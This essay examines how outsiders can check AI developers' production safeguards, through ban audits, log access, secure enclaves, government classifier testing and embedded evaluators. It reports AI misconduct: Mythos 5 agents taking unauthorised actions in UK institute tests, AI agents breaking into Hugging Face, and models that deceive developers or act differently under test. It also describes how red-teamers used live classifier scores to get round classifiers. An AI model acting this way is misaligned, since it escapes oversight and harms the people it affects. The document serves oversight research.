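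Outsiders cannot work out what share of bans are wrong from the number of successful appeals. If 1% of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 were mistaken, that would be 114,000 accounts, far more than the 42,000 it restored on appeal. An independent reviewer could estimate the error rate from a random sample of bans. At a 1% error rate, a sample of 1,000 would be expected to contain about ten mistakes, which would put the true rate between roughly 0.5% and 1.8%. Sorting the sample by the reason for each ban would separate people whom a weapons classifier wrongly flagged from people who had only signed up from an unsupported country.

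The other is the number of abusers the safeguards miss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's classifiers identify 800 abusive accounts, tips from police and security firms identify 100, and 60 accounts appear on both lists. The classifiers have then caught 60% of the accounts found through tips. If they catch the same share of all abusive accounts, there are about 1,333 in total, and about 493 are on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The method assumes that the two lists are independent. Careful attackers probably escape both, which would make the estimate too low, but a low estimate would still be better than none.

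Dates in the files would show how long an account broke the rules before anyone acted, and how long a person whose account was wrongly closed waited for an answer. Conversations alone cannot show these delays, and the pilot could not have measured either one. Anthropic drew a separate random sample for each study, partly to protect privacy, and would need to revisit its privacy analysis if researchers followed the same users over time.

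The pilot's results contained no bans or appeals, and no outside researcher has published a well-known study of an AI developer's individual enforcement files.

Developers do publish accounts of misuse, which help other companies know what to look for. In a March 2025 report, Anthropic described recruitment fraud, malware development and a network of fake social media accounts for political influence, all of which had used Claude. These reports cannot replace the records, because the company picks the cases and nearly all of them are ones it caught. Readers cannot check the evidence, and they do not learn how many similar operations went unnoticed or how many innocent accounts the same search flagged.

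### Tiered access to system logs

Strauss and colleagues, who also found that few papers study deployed systems, want companies to open their logs in tiers. Companies would provide a secure connection to three kinds of data about high-risk uses: event logs, traces of what the system did at each step, and records of the model's version, training methods and known limitations. The event logs would be protected by differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no one can tell whether a particular person is in them. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed.

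The traces are the most valuable part for studying production safeguards. If they recorded each classifier's version, score and decision, an outsider could link a wrongly blocked question to the component that blocked it. Noise in the event logs makes rare events hard to study. Noise of plus or minus ten hardly affects a count of 10,000 homework questions, but it would obscure a count of five attempts to make a nerve agent.

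The proposal borrows from finance. American banks must report to the Treasury's financial crimes bureau any transactions that look criminal. The law shields them from civil liability for reports made in good faith, and penalises those who fail to report or who misuse the reports. This is a good model for getting firms to disclose things that look bad for them, but a weaker one for research, because the reports are secret and a bank may not even reveal that one exists. A scheme that copied it exactly would give information to the government but not to academics.

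Strauss and colleagues think access would cost companies little, since common monitoring tools already store such logs in similar formats. Anthropic's pilot suggests access would cost more than that, and that formatting the logs is probably a small part of the expense. Its staff reviewed every cluster by hand and its lawyers approved every set of questions, even though the results were only summaries.

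### Secure computing environments

Another approach is to send the researcher's query to where the data is held. The non-profit OpenMined builds software for this, and *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two trials of it.

The French video platform Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers imitation data to develop their code with. The researchers asked whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos and submitted code to find out. Dailymotion approved the code and ran it on the real data, which the researchers never saw. It then gave them the result, which was that the algorithm did not disproportionately favour these videos.

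The second trial, with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), tested a way to run an evaluation without Anthropic revealing its model's weights or the institute revealing its biology questions. OpenMined put the model and the questions in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can issue certificates showing which code it ran. Both parties had to approve the code, and the test itself took under two hours. It was a rehearsal using GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and biology questions that were also public. Beers and Toner expect that running the largest models this way will take significant engineering.

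The trial tested a model and used no customer data, so Dailymotion is the closer precedent for usage logs. The enclave would have suited Anthropic's nuclear classifier, because neither the company nor the US government could show the other its data. If an enclave had held both the classified warning signs and real conversations, the government's experts could have counted the conversations that matched the signs and compared that count with the classifier's flags, without Anthropic seeing the signs. Anthropic saw the institute's test code in the trial, so the signs would have to be in the protected data, not in the code. The two sides would also have to agree on how much detail the results could contain.

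A researcher who cannot see the data still cannot easily notice when the code has misread it, a problem the pilot teams had with Claude's answers. The company also decides which questions to allow, and in every trial that Beers and Toner describe, the owner of the system could refuse. They note that companies might delete inconvenient logs before an audit, and that future versions of the software would need to detect this. They conclude that companies can no longer cite privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons for refusing access, and that the remaining obstacles call for legislation.

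### Laws that open platform data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already gives researchers a way to get data from social media companies and other online platforms, as well as search engines, with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. A national regulator then sends the company a reasoned request on the researcher's behalf. The research must concern systemic risks, which include illegal content and threats to public security, so a study of whether a product helps people build weapons would plausibly qualify.

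The law applies only to services that the European Commission has designated. Burnat and Davidson's 2024 list includes Facebook, TikTok, X, Bing and Google Search but no stand-alone chatbot. ChatGPT's search function became the obvious candidate for designation in 2025, when OpenAI reported that it had about 120 million monthly users in the EU. If the Commission designated it, the duty might still cover only searches and not ordinary conversations, where most requests for dangerous help would occur.

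Experience with the platforms that the law does cover is discouraging. Burnat and Davidson compared the policies of 19 designated services with the requirements of Article 40 up to the end of 2024. X had closed its programme for academics in 2023 and directed them to paid access costing up to $5,000 a month. It announced a new research service in January 2024 but had given no details by December. Commercial partners still had extensive access on the four platforms that Burnat and Davidson studied most closely. One of these was Reddit, which the Commission had not designated. Burnat and Davidson conclude that the barriers are institutional, since techniques for protecting privacy already exist.

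Timing may explain some of this poor showing, because the Commission's detailed rules for vetted access took effect only in October 2025. A chatbot company would also start from a different position, because almost everything it holds is private. Much of what social media platforms hold is already public, and the dispute with them is mostly over bulk access.

Beers and Toner point to a proposed U.S. law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, under which the National Science Foundation would vet research projects and social media companies would have to supply the data. The act would need new wording to cover chatbots.

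### Privacy and liability

Privacy is the stronger of the two main objections. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and they did not agree to have strangers study the conversations. Summaries address most of this concern for ordinary usage data. The Imperial College test is evidence that they can work, though it covered only two weeks and one release. Enforcement files are harder to protect because a single ban may involve a few people whom a newspaper has already named, and no minimum cluster size protects them without hiding the case. Outside checks would most help the people most exposed by a wrongful ban, but for these files it would be safer to let a vetted reviewer read a sample on the company's premises and publish only error rates.

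Liability is harder to judge from outside, because companies rarely discuss it. Strauss and colleagues argue that detailed logs can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, which no firm wants to advertise. They propose a legal safe harbor, but it could also shield companies from lawsuits by people their products have harmed. The banking rule protects a bank from liability for filing a report, but not for laundering the money. A similar rule for AI companies could bar lawsuits over sharing records with researchers but still allow lawsuits over the harm itself. Companies would still fear what the researchers found, so such a rule is unlikely to bring out the most damaging records unless the law also requires companies to share them.

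## Privileged access for government testers and embedded assessors

A company that won't publish its classifier scores can still show them to a few outsiders it trusts. Those outsiders keep much of what they see confidential and release only what the company allows. This kind of access has produced the most detailed documented outside examination of a production safeguard. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI extended this access by letting staff from evaluation organisations work inside the companies.

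### Government testers and Anthropic's classifiers

The testers came from the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of work that began with consultations and grew into repeated tests of several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

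The testers had far more to work with than a customer or a typical bounty hunter has.

| What the testers received | What a customer has | What the difference made possible |
|---|---|---|
| Early classifier versions, before launch | The released version | Finding faults while Anthropic could still change the design |
| Models with no protection, full protection and stages between | Full protection only | Developing an attack on the bare model, then adapting it to each added layer |
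| A helpful-only model | A model trained to refuse | Judging how much of a harmful answer a jailbreak recovered |
| Design documents, known vulnerabilities and safeguards reports | Published papers and summaries | Aiming at likely weak points instead of searching blindly |
| Detailed content policies, with specific prohibited requests and grading criteria | The public usage policy | Telling a real failure from an answer Anthropic never meant to block |
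| Live classifier scores | A reply or a block | Seeing whether a change to a prompt had brought it closer to passing |

The live scores probably saved the most time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier blocks anything above 0.50 and an attacker's first prompt scores 0.97. Ten rewritten versions score between 0.96 and 0.71. A customer would see ten identical refusals, while a tester who can read the scores would keep the version at 0.71 and build on it. Testers with scores should therefore break a classifier sooner than equally skilled attackers without them, so the hours they need are a poor measure of how long the product would resist attack. But the weaknesses they find are real, and a patient attacker might eventually find them without the scores.

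The government teams found several kinds of weakness, some before release and some after. Anthropic patched some of them and improved its detection of others. In one case it concluded that fixing the single attack would not be enough, so it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks. The teams also questioned the evidence behind Anthropic's threat models, its monitoring after launch and its plans for responding quickly to new jailbreaks.

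Anthropic attributes part of this success to the length of the collaboration and to daily contact during critical phases. It found that government experts and bug bounties complement each other, because a bounty brings in many varied reports while a specialist team can develop a subtle attack that requires deep knowledge of the system. The governments also brought expertise in intelligence analysis and national security that few university departments have.

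This account comes from Anthropic, the company that owned the classifiers. It gives no number of attempts and no success rates, so a reader cannot tell how much harder the classifiers were to beat at the end of the year than at the start. The testing it describes covered only attacks and did not measure false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every pharmacology student's question about nerve agents could have passed. The resources Anthropic lists do not include user conversations or records of banned accounts.

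### Access that a company can refuse

Anthropic described its work with the two governments as voluntary, and a year later it declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report in which people familiar with the matter said the decision had caused concern in the British government. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations for sensitive cybersecurity and biology work. Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can buy, is the same underlying model with safeguards that block such work. The Cabinet Office responded that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with the industry, including Anthropic.

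Neither side has publicly explained the decision. The restriction to American organisations can't be the whole reason, because Anthropic had restricted the earlier Mythos 5 in the same way and the institute still tested it. What happened in those tests may be another reason. The institute had deliberately given AI agents internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took 19 unauthorised actions, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. Anthropic acknowledged that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had contributed. It then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened containment.

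If that was the reason, the caution is understandable, but an outside check would have been especially useful then. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The institute had seen the older model misbehave, so it would have been well placed to examine the improvement. It could still test Mythos 5.1 later, but only after Anthropic had launched it with whatever safeguards it had.

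The episode shows that Anthropic decides which versions a government sees and when. An academic who planned a three-year study around such access could not be sure it would last beyond the next model. The episode does not show that Anthropic has ended the cooperation, or establish whether the institute tested the classifiers on Fable 5.1.

### Why evaluators wanted desks inside the companies

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued that testing a finished model shortly before launch is not enough. It warned that some of the worst accidents could happen while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as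 whether the company's monitors cover every use and what staff do after an alarm.

Apollo wrote about models that escape their developers' control, but its point about procedures applies equally to misuse by customers. Examining a finished model can't show how many flags reviewers dismiss or how long an abusive account stays open.

The companies had just accepted the general argument. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Both companies also made commitments under a White House accord on superintelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That is much less specific than Altman's promise.

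### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic acted first, on 15 October. It gave six people from METR equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Their access is almost the same as that of the company's own risk assessment team (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. It requires evaluators to be independent, with no shares in the company and no financial dependence on it. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

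The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

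METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR also noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion. Readers can see roughly where evidence is missing but cannot assess that evidence themselves.

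### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common rules on scope, a secure on-site environment, disputes, conversations with staff, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

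| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports, limits on using what employees say |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within the run; a second assessment, of a monitor, has preliminary agreement |
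| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks, no payment, no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, with some findings published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. From early December, the non-profit's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also read selected internal evaluations and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI must approve each person beforehand and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and workspace, but Transluce accepts no fee.

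Transluce can request more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will state what Transluce requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected the conclusions. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. Because Transluce cannot publish results about unreleased models, only OpenAI and that committee would see any alarming findings about them.

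Apollo has a different restriction, on what it learns by talking to people. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo may also describe the conditions of its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement. Apollo's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), do not allow OpenAI to demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

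### Criticism and OpenAI's replies

Safety researchers objected within days that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of them seemed free to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

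Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He has a grievance, but he had also been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Transluce, which has no such grievance, also says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

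OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and they can use a set process to get formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the assessors had deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Deep access can still be narrow, since a team might examine one training run in great detail and see nothing else.

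The dispute escalated in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give and said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access on offer could not settle the claims Apollo was supposed to assess.

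The announcement promised Apollo access to "selected" models and training checkpoints for the first stage of its work, wording that either side could interpret its own way. But one of Apollo's four questions is whether models have tried to subvert their controls during internal use. Apollo cannot answer that with evidence from part of one training run, so OpenAI would eventually have to widen the access or drop the question.

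Chen's complaint also shows that Apollo was asking for more access from the same company it criticised in public. This position probably discourages assessors from criticising their hosts, though it didn't stop Apollo.

### How far the assessments cover customers' safeguards

The embedded assessments mostly do not cover the safeguards customers encounter. OpenAI says its initial assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. These safeguards are largely monitors that watch OpenAI's own models for misbehaviour. Apollo, METR and Transluce are studying models that might act against their developers, while Goodfire is helping OpenAI understand its training runs. None of them has announced a study of wrongly blocked customers, account bans or misuse that classifiers missed.

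OpenAI's staff use new models behind the same cyber and biology classifiers as the public, so an assessor studying internal use might come across records from those classifiers. But the requests in those records would come from AI researchers, who presumably ask fewer questions about schoolwork or illness than the public and have much less reason to hide a malicious purpose. A false positive rate measured on their requests would not apply to customers.

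METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It gives METR staff nearly the same access as the company's risk team, so they could in principle study the classifiers on Claude.ai. METR chose to start with the acceleration of AI research, which matters for risks well beyond misuse, and with a team of six it has to leave most other subjects for later.

Earlier outside testing also concentrated on the models. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of unreleased models since GPT-4. For GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of long-running autonomous work, scheming, deception, laboratory planning in biology and offensive hacking. These assessments show what a model can do or tends to do, and a company can use the results to judge how strong its safeguards need to be. Testing the safeguards themselves requires different work, such as the two government bodies' testing or SecureBio's comparison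 of OpenAI's model with its classifiers on and off.

METR's assessment at OpenAI comes closest to a design that would work for production safeguards. METR examines one training run for failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed, with access to the monitoring records and samples of what the model did. Assessors could examine a month of customer conversations about biology in the same way, with access to the classifier scores and reviewers' decisions, and look for harmful requests that nobody had flagged.

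Privacy makes production safeguards harder to study than a training run, which contains few if any customers' secrets. Assessors could submit code for the company to run, as Dailymotion's researchers did, and read only a small sample of conversations in a secure room to check the labels. Employee-like access would help even if assessors never opened a conversation, since they could ask a reviewer why the team dismisses a certain kind of flag.

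### Grading access

Phrases like "deep access" and "employee-like access" are vague enough that the parties can disagree in good faith about what they mean. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a more exact vocabulary in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They observe that outside evaluators often have limited model access, information and time, and that each of these limits can make an evaluation less rigorous.

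Their taxonomy therefore separates access to the model, information about it and the time allowed. It combines the first two into three levels:

- **Access level 1** is black-box access, meaning prompts and replies only, with minimal information.
- **Access level 2** is grey-box access, which adds a partial view of the model's workings or more control over it, with substantial information.
- **Access level 3** is white-box access, a full view of the model's internals, with comprehensive information.

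On this scale, an ordinary customer has the lowest level of access. The government testers of Anthropic's classifiers probably reached the middle level, since they had unprotected models, scores and detailed documents, but Anthropic does not mention giving them the weights. Transluce's access to raw reasoning also fits the middle level for the models it can use, though OpenAI selects the documents.

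The scale suits tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities, but it would mislead anyone using it to grade access to safeguards. A researcher with all of the main model's weights could study its behaviour in detail and still not know how often a separate classifier blocks harmless questions. Access to safeguards needs its own list, and no known arrangement covers everything on it.

| Evidence about safeguards | Ordinary customer | Government testers at Anthropic | Teams in Anthropic's usage data pilot |
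|---|---|---|---|
| Model with classifiers switched off | No, except for some vetted users | Yes | No |
| Classifier scores | No | Yes | No |
| Detailed policies behind the classifiers | No | Yes | No |
| Other people's conversations | No | Not among the listed resources | Summaries only |
| Bans and appeals | Own case only | Not among the listed resources | No |

The government testers could study attacks but not ordinary use, while the pilot teams could study ordinary use but not the classifiers. Measuring a classifier's precision requires its decisions on real traffic and a way to judge whether they were correct. Either group could have measured precision with a small part of the access the other received.

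Whether testers get enough time is easier to judge. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU code as calling at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, says that evaluating a substantially new system often takes at least that long. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments would have taken too long.

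Transluce's six weeks include 30 working days before subtracting holidays, and Apollo's four months include more than 80, so both pilots meet the minimum. But 20 days of testing a safeguard that keeps changing may be less useful than five days of testing a fixed one. A company can replace a classifier within days, so a useful standard would also require it to freeze a version for the length of the test, or at least to log every change.

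Transluce plans to use AEF-1 as a template for reporting the conditions of its work at OpenAI. This takes little effort, and readers could compare two reports to see which team had chosen its own questions or had a request refused. Such a standard cannot make a company grant access, but reports that follow it can show when "employee-like" access was limited to six weeks and a handful of models.

### Assurance and research

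Privileged access can serve two purposes, assurance and research, which people often confuse. Assurance means checking whether a particular claim by a company is true, such as the claim that its classifiers stop nearly all requests for help with chemical weapons. It produces a judgement from someone the public has reason to trust. Research aims to answer a general question, such as whether scoring a reply together with its prompt catches more attacks. It produces a method and evidence that other people can check and use.

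Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is explicitly a plan for assurance. Developers would state safety claims, and embedded evaluators would try to verify or falsify them and report publicly, as auditors do in other high-stakes industries. This design suits classifiers well. For example, an assessor could check the claim "Our reviewers upheld at least half of last month's weapons flags" in a week from a random sample of a few hundred flags.

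How much an assessor's approval is worth depends on how likely the assessor was to notice a fault. In an example with invented figures, a reader thinks it is equally likely that a safeguard works as described or that it doesn't. An assessor with broad access would approve a working safeguard 95% of the time and a faulty one 30% of the time. After an approval, the reader's confidence should rise to

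0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 76%.

If narrow access means the assessor would also approve 60% of faulty safeguards, the same approval raises the reader's confidence only to 61%. Narrow access weakens criticism less, since a refusal to approve would lower confidence to about 11%, compared with about 7% under broad access. A restricted assessment can therefore still damage a company's reputation but can't improve it much, which gives OpenAI its own reason to grant Apollo the wider scope.

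Secrecy hinders assurance less than it hinders research. The government testers could tell Anthropic exactly how they had beaten its classifiers, and Anthropic could fix the faults without revealing the attacks to anyone else. An academic paper with the same detail would have helped attackers until the fix was ready. For dangerous weaknesses in a live product, it is usually better to report privately first and then make a general public statement.

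However, almost nobody else learns from the work. Readers of Anthropic's account know that two expert teams found weaknesses and that a redesign followed, but someone building a classifier at another company or a university cannot measure how much the redesign helped or test it against the same attacks. Anthropic's later paper on its exchange classifier gave outsiders much more to work with than the announcement of the testing did.

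Confidential work also makes an assessor's mistakes harder to catch. If METR misjudged ambiguous evidence about Anthropic, the people best able to notice would be Anthropic's staff and METR's own team, whereas in open research an outsider can repeat the analysis. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

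Companies have opened their offices to only a handful of organisations, and OpenAI vets the individuals Transluce sends. *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, which drew on published papers and interviews with AI researchers, found that access considerably influences which questions researchers study. Some had dropped projects because they could not get suitable models. The study concerned models, but the effect should be stronger for safeguards because outside researchers also lack the classifiers and the traffic, and six embedded staff can't make up for the projects those researchers never start.

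Assessors who work with confidential data can still make part of their work repeatable if they plan for it. They could write code that runs on both private traffic and a public collection such as WildChat, then publish the code and the public results in full. Outsiders could reproduce the public results and check the method for errors. For the private traffic, the assessors would release a few totals, such as how many flags they sampled, how many they judged correct and how often two reviewers disagreed.

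A different team could later run the same code inside the same company, which would test the assessors' judgement without making private data public. If the code also ran inside a second company, readers could compare the two companies' classifiers by the same method, after allowing for differences in their users and rules. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it would need both companies' agreement to publish the comparison, and each would have to agree before knowing which would look worse.

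## How little is published, and why the work has less standing

Outsiders see little of production safeguards, so they are likely to publish little about them. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). They classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability, and found only four papers on moderation and filtering.

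### Where the count of four comes from

Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. It held nothing by Anthropic, so the researchers also gathered papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They removed about half of the collection by searching for words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing". An OpenAI model then read the titles and abstracts of the rest, rejected most of them, and put each remaining paper into one of eight categories. None of the categories is for safeguards, so a paper about a jailbreak classifier could end up under alignment, testing, or privacy and security. The researchers do not explain how they got the figure of four, and they do not report checking the model's labels against human judgement.

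Judging by their titles, two of the four papers are about Google's review of advertisements, one is about moderators of open-source software projects, and one is about toxic posts. None seems to be about chatbot safeguards.

The study's count is also too low. Anthropic's first paper on Constitutional Classifiers appeared in January 2025, within the study's period, and the researchers had searched Anthropic's website. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites eight papers from 2023 to 2025 on classifiers that detect harmful prompts or conversations, though some of these may come from institutions outside the study.

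Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation, and found that they made up 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. In their summary, AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), they conclude from the 4% that 96% of the companies' "safety" output deals only with concerns before release. That doesn't follow, because the 4% is a share of all generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety.

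The finding that companies concentrate on alignment and testing is better supported, since it rests on hundreds of papers. But when the researchers had two AI models recheck the testing papers, the models classified 15% to 35% of them as dealing substantively with systems in use.

### Later counts

Two later counts cover many more institutions because they select papers by conference instead of by employer. Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for *Whose Safety?*, a study of how safety research treats racial harm. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers 55,794 papers from three of the same conferences, with a later end date. Both counts rely on titles and abstracts and give each safety paper one main topic.

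| Main topic | Silva, ten conferences, 2020–2025 | *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, three conferences, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (34.9%) | 657 (28.2%) |
| Alignment training | 398 (18.2%) | 457 (19.6%) |
| Red-teaming | 422 (19.3%) | 286 (12.3%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 (5.8%) | 298 (12.8%) |
| Safeguards | 124 (5.7%) | 199 (8.5%) |
| Monitoring | 18 (0.8%) | 53 (2.3%) |
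| All safety papers | 2,182 | 2,328 |

Some research on safeguards is therefore published, but not much. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has three to six times as many papers.

The boundaries between topics are loose. The two counts differ widely on red-teaming and adversarial robustness, but their totals for the two topics combined are similar, at 549 and 584. Anthropic's 2026 classifier paper describes attacks, a probe of the model's internal activations, and a filter for live traffic, so it could plausibly count under four of the headings. A count that gives each paper one label will miss some work on safeguards.

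Conference counts also leave out preprints, workshops and company reports, where much safety research appears. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) covers 3,555 papers on AI safety and ethics, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. One author coded the papers by hand, giving each up to three labels. The label for post-deployment monitoring appears 50 times, so even in this broader collection at most 1.4% of the papers received it.

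### What citations measure

None of these counts measures standing. Citations come closer, and Strauss and colleagues divide them among the authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. This stops a company from getting full credit when only one of many authors works there, but it counts a lead author the same as a minor contributor.

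On this measure the companies produced 1,527 papers with an average of 78 citations, and the universities produced 3,578 with an average of 22. The averages differ greatly between companies. OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations and Microsoft's averaged 32, about the same as the University of Washington's 30. OpenAI's total of 17,709 citations leaves out its best-known alignment paper, which has about 13,000. Because one missing paper can change a total this much, the measure is a rough guide to influence and an even rougher guide to esteem.

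The companies' lead also extends beyond safety. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of hundreds of thousands of AI conference articles, in which papers by industrial teams were more likely to be highly cited. In their own data, Strauss and colleagues found that a company paper was several times as likely as a university paper to be among the most cited 1%, even after allowing for topic.

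If company papers attract attention whatever they are about, a subject on which companies publish little will have few famous papers for others to build on, and it could lose standing without anyone looking down on it. By contrast, Strauss and colleagues credit applied alignment research with helping to bring OpenAI's and Anthropic's research and products to prominence. The training methods that made models safer also made them more useful to every customer, whereas most customers notice a classifier only when it blocks them.

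### Explanations for low standing

The case that researchers hold safeguards work in low regard is therefore indirect. Several explanations are plausible, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Machine learning conferences favour results that other people can check on shared tests, and a flag rate on private traffic can't be checked that way. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics and only 0.8% draw on evidence from deployed systems. But the companies' alignment papers often depend on private models and training data too, and they are among the most cited work in the field. Outsiders can usually try an alignment method on an open model and see whether a public score improves. They can also copy a classifier recipe, as FAR.AI did, but they can't find out how it would perform on a real service. Irreproducibility probably harms papers about measurement more than papers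 about methods.

Some findings apply to only one product. A false positive rate, for example, applies to one version of one company's classifier. Journals and conferences do publish product-specific work, but sometimes only as short papers. The two Google advertising papers that Strauss and colleagues counted each take up two pages in the proceedings of a conference on web search and data mining. That is enough space to report what a company built, but it leaves little room for a general lesson.

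Safeguards research may have less standing because it offers little theoretical novelty. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a guide to the field's research agendas, labels the general approach of safeguards research "Engineering", but this is weak evidence because the label describes a method and isn't necessarily a judgement of worth.

There is better evidence about a related kind of work, the work on data for AI. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people who were building AI for uses such as cancer detection and landslide warning in India, Africa and the United States. They found that AI developers treat it as "operational" compared with the "lionized" work of inventing models. Neglecting data led to chains of later problems, and 92% of those interviewed had experienced at least one. For example,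 models trained to detect eye disease on clean images failed in clinics because of specks of dust.

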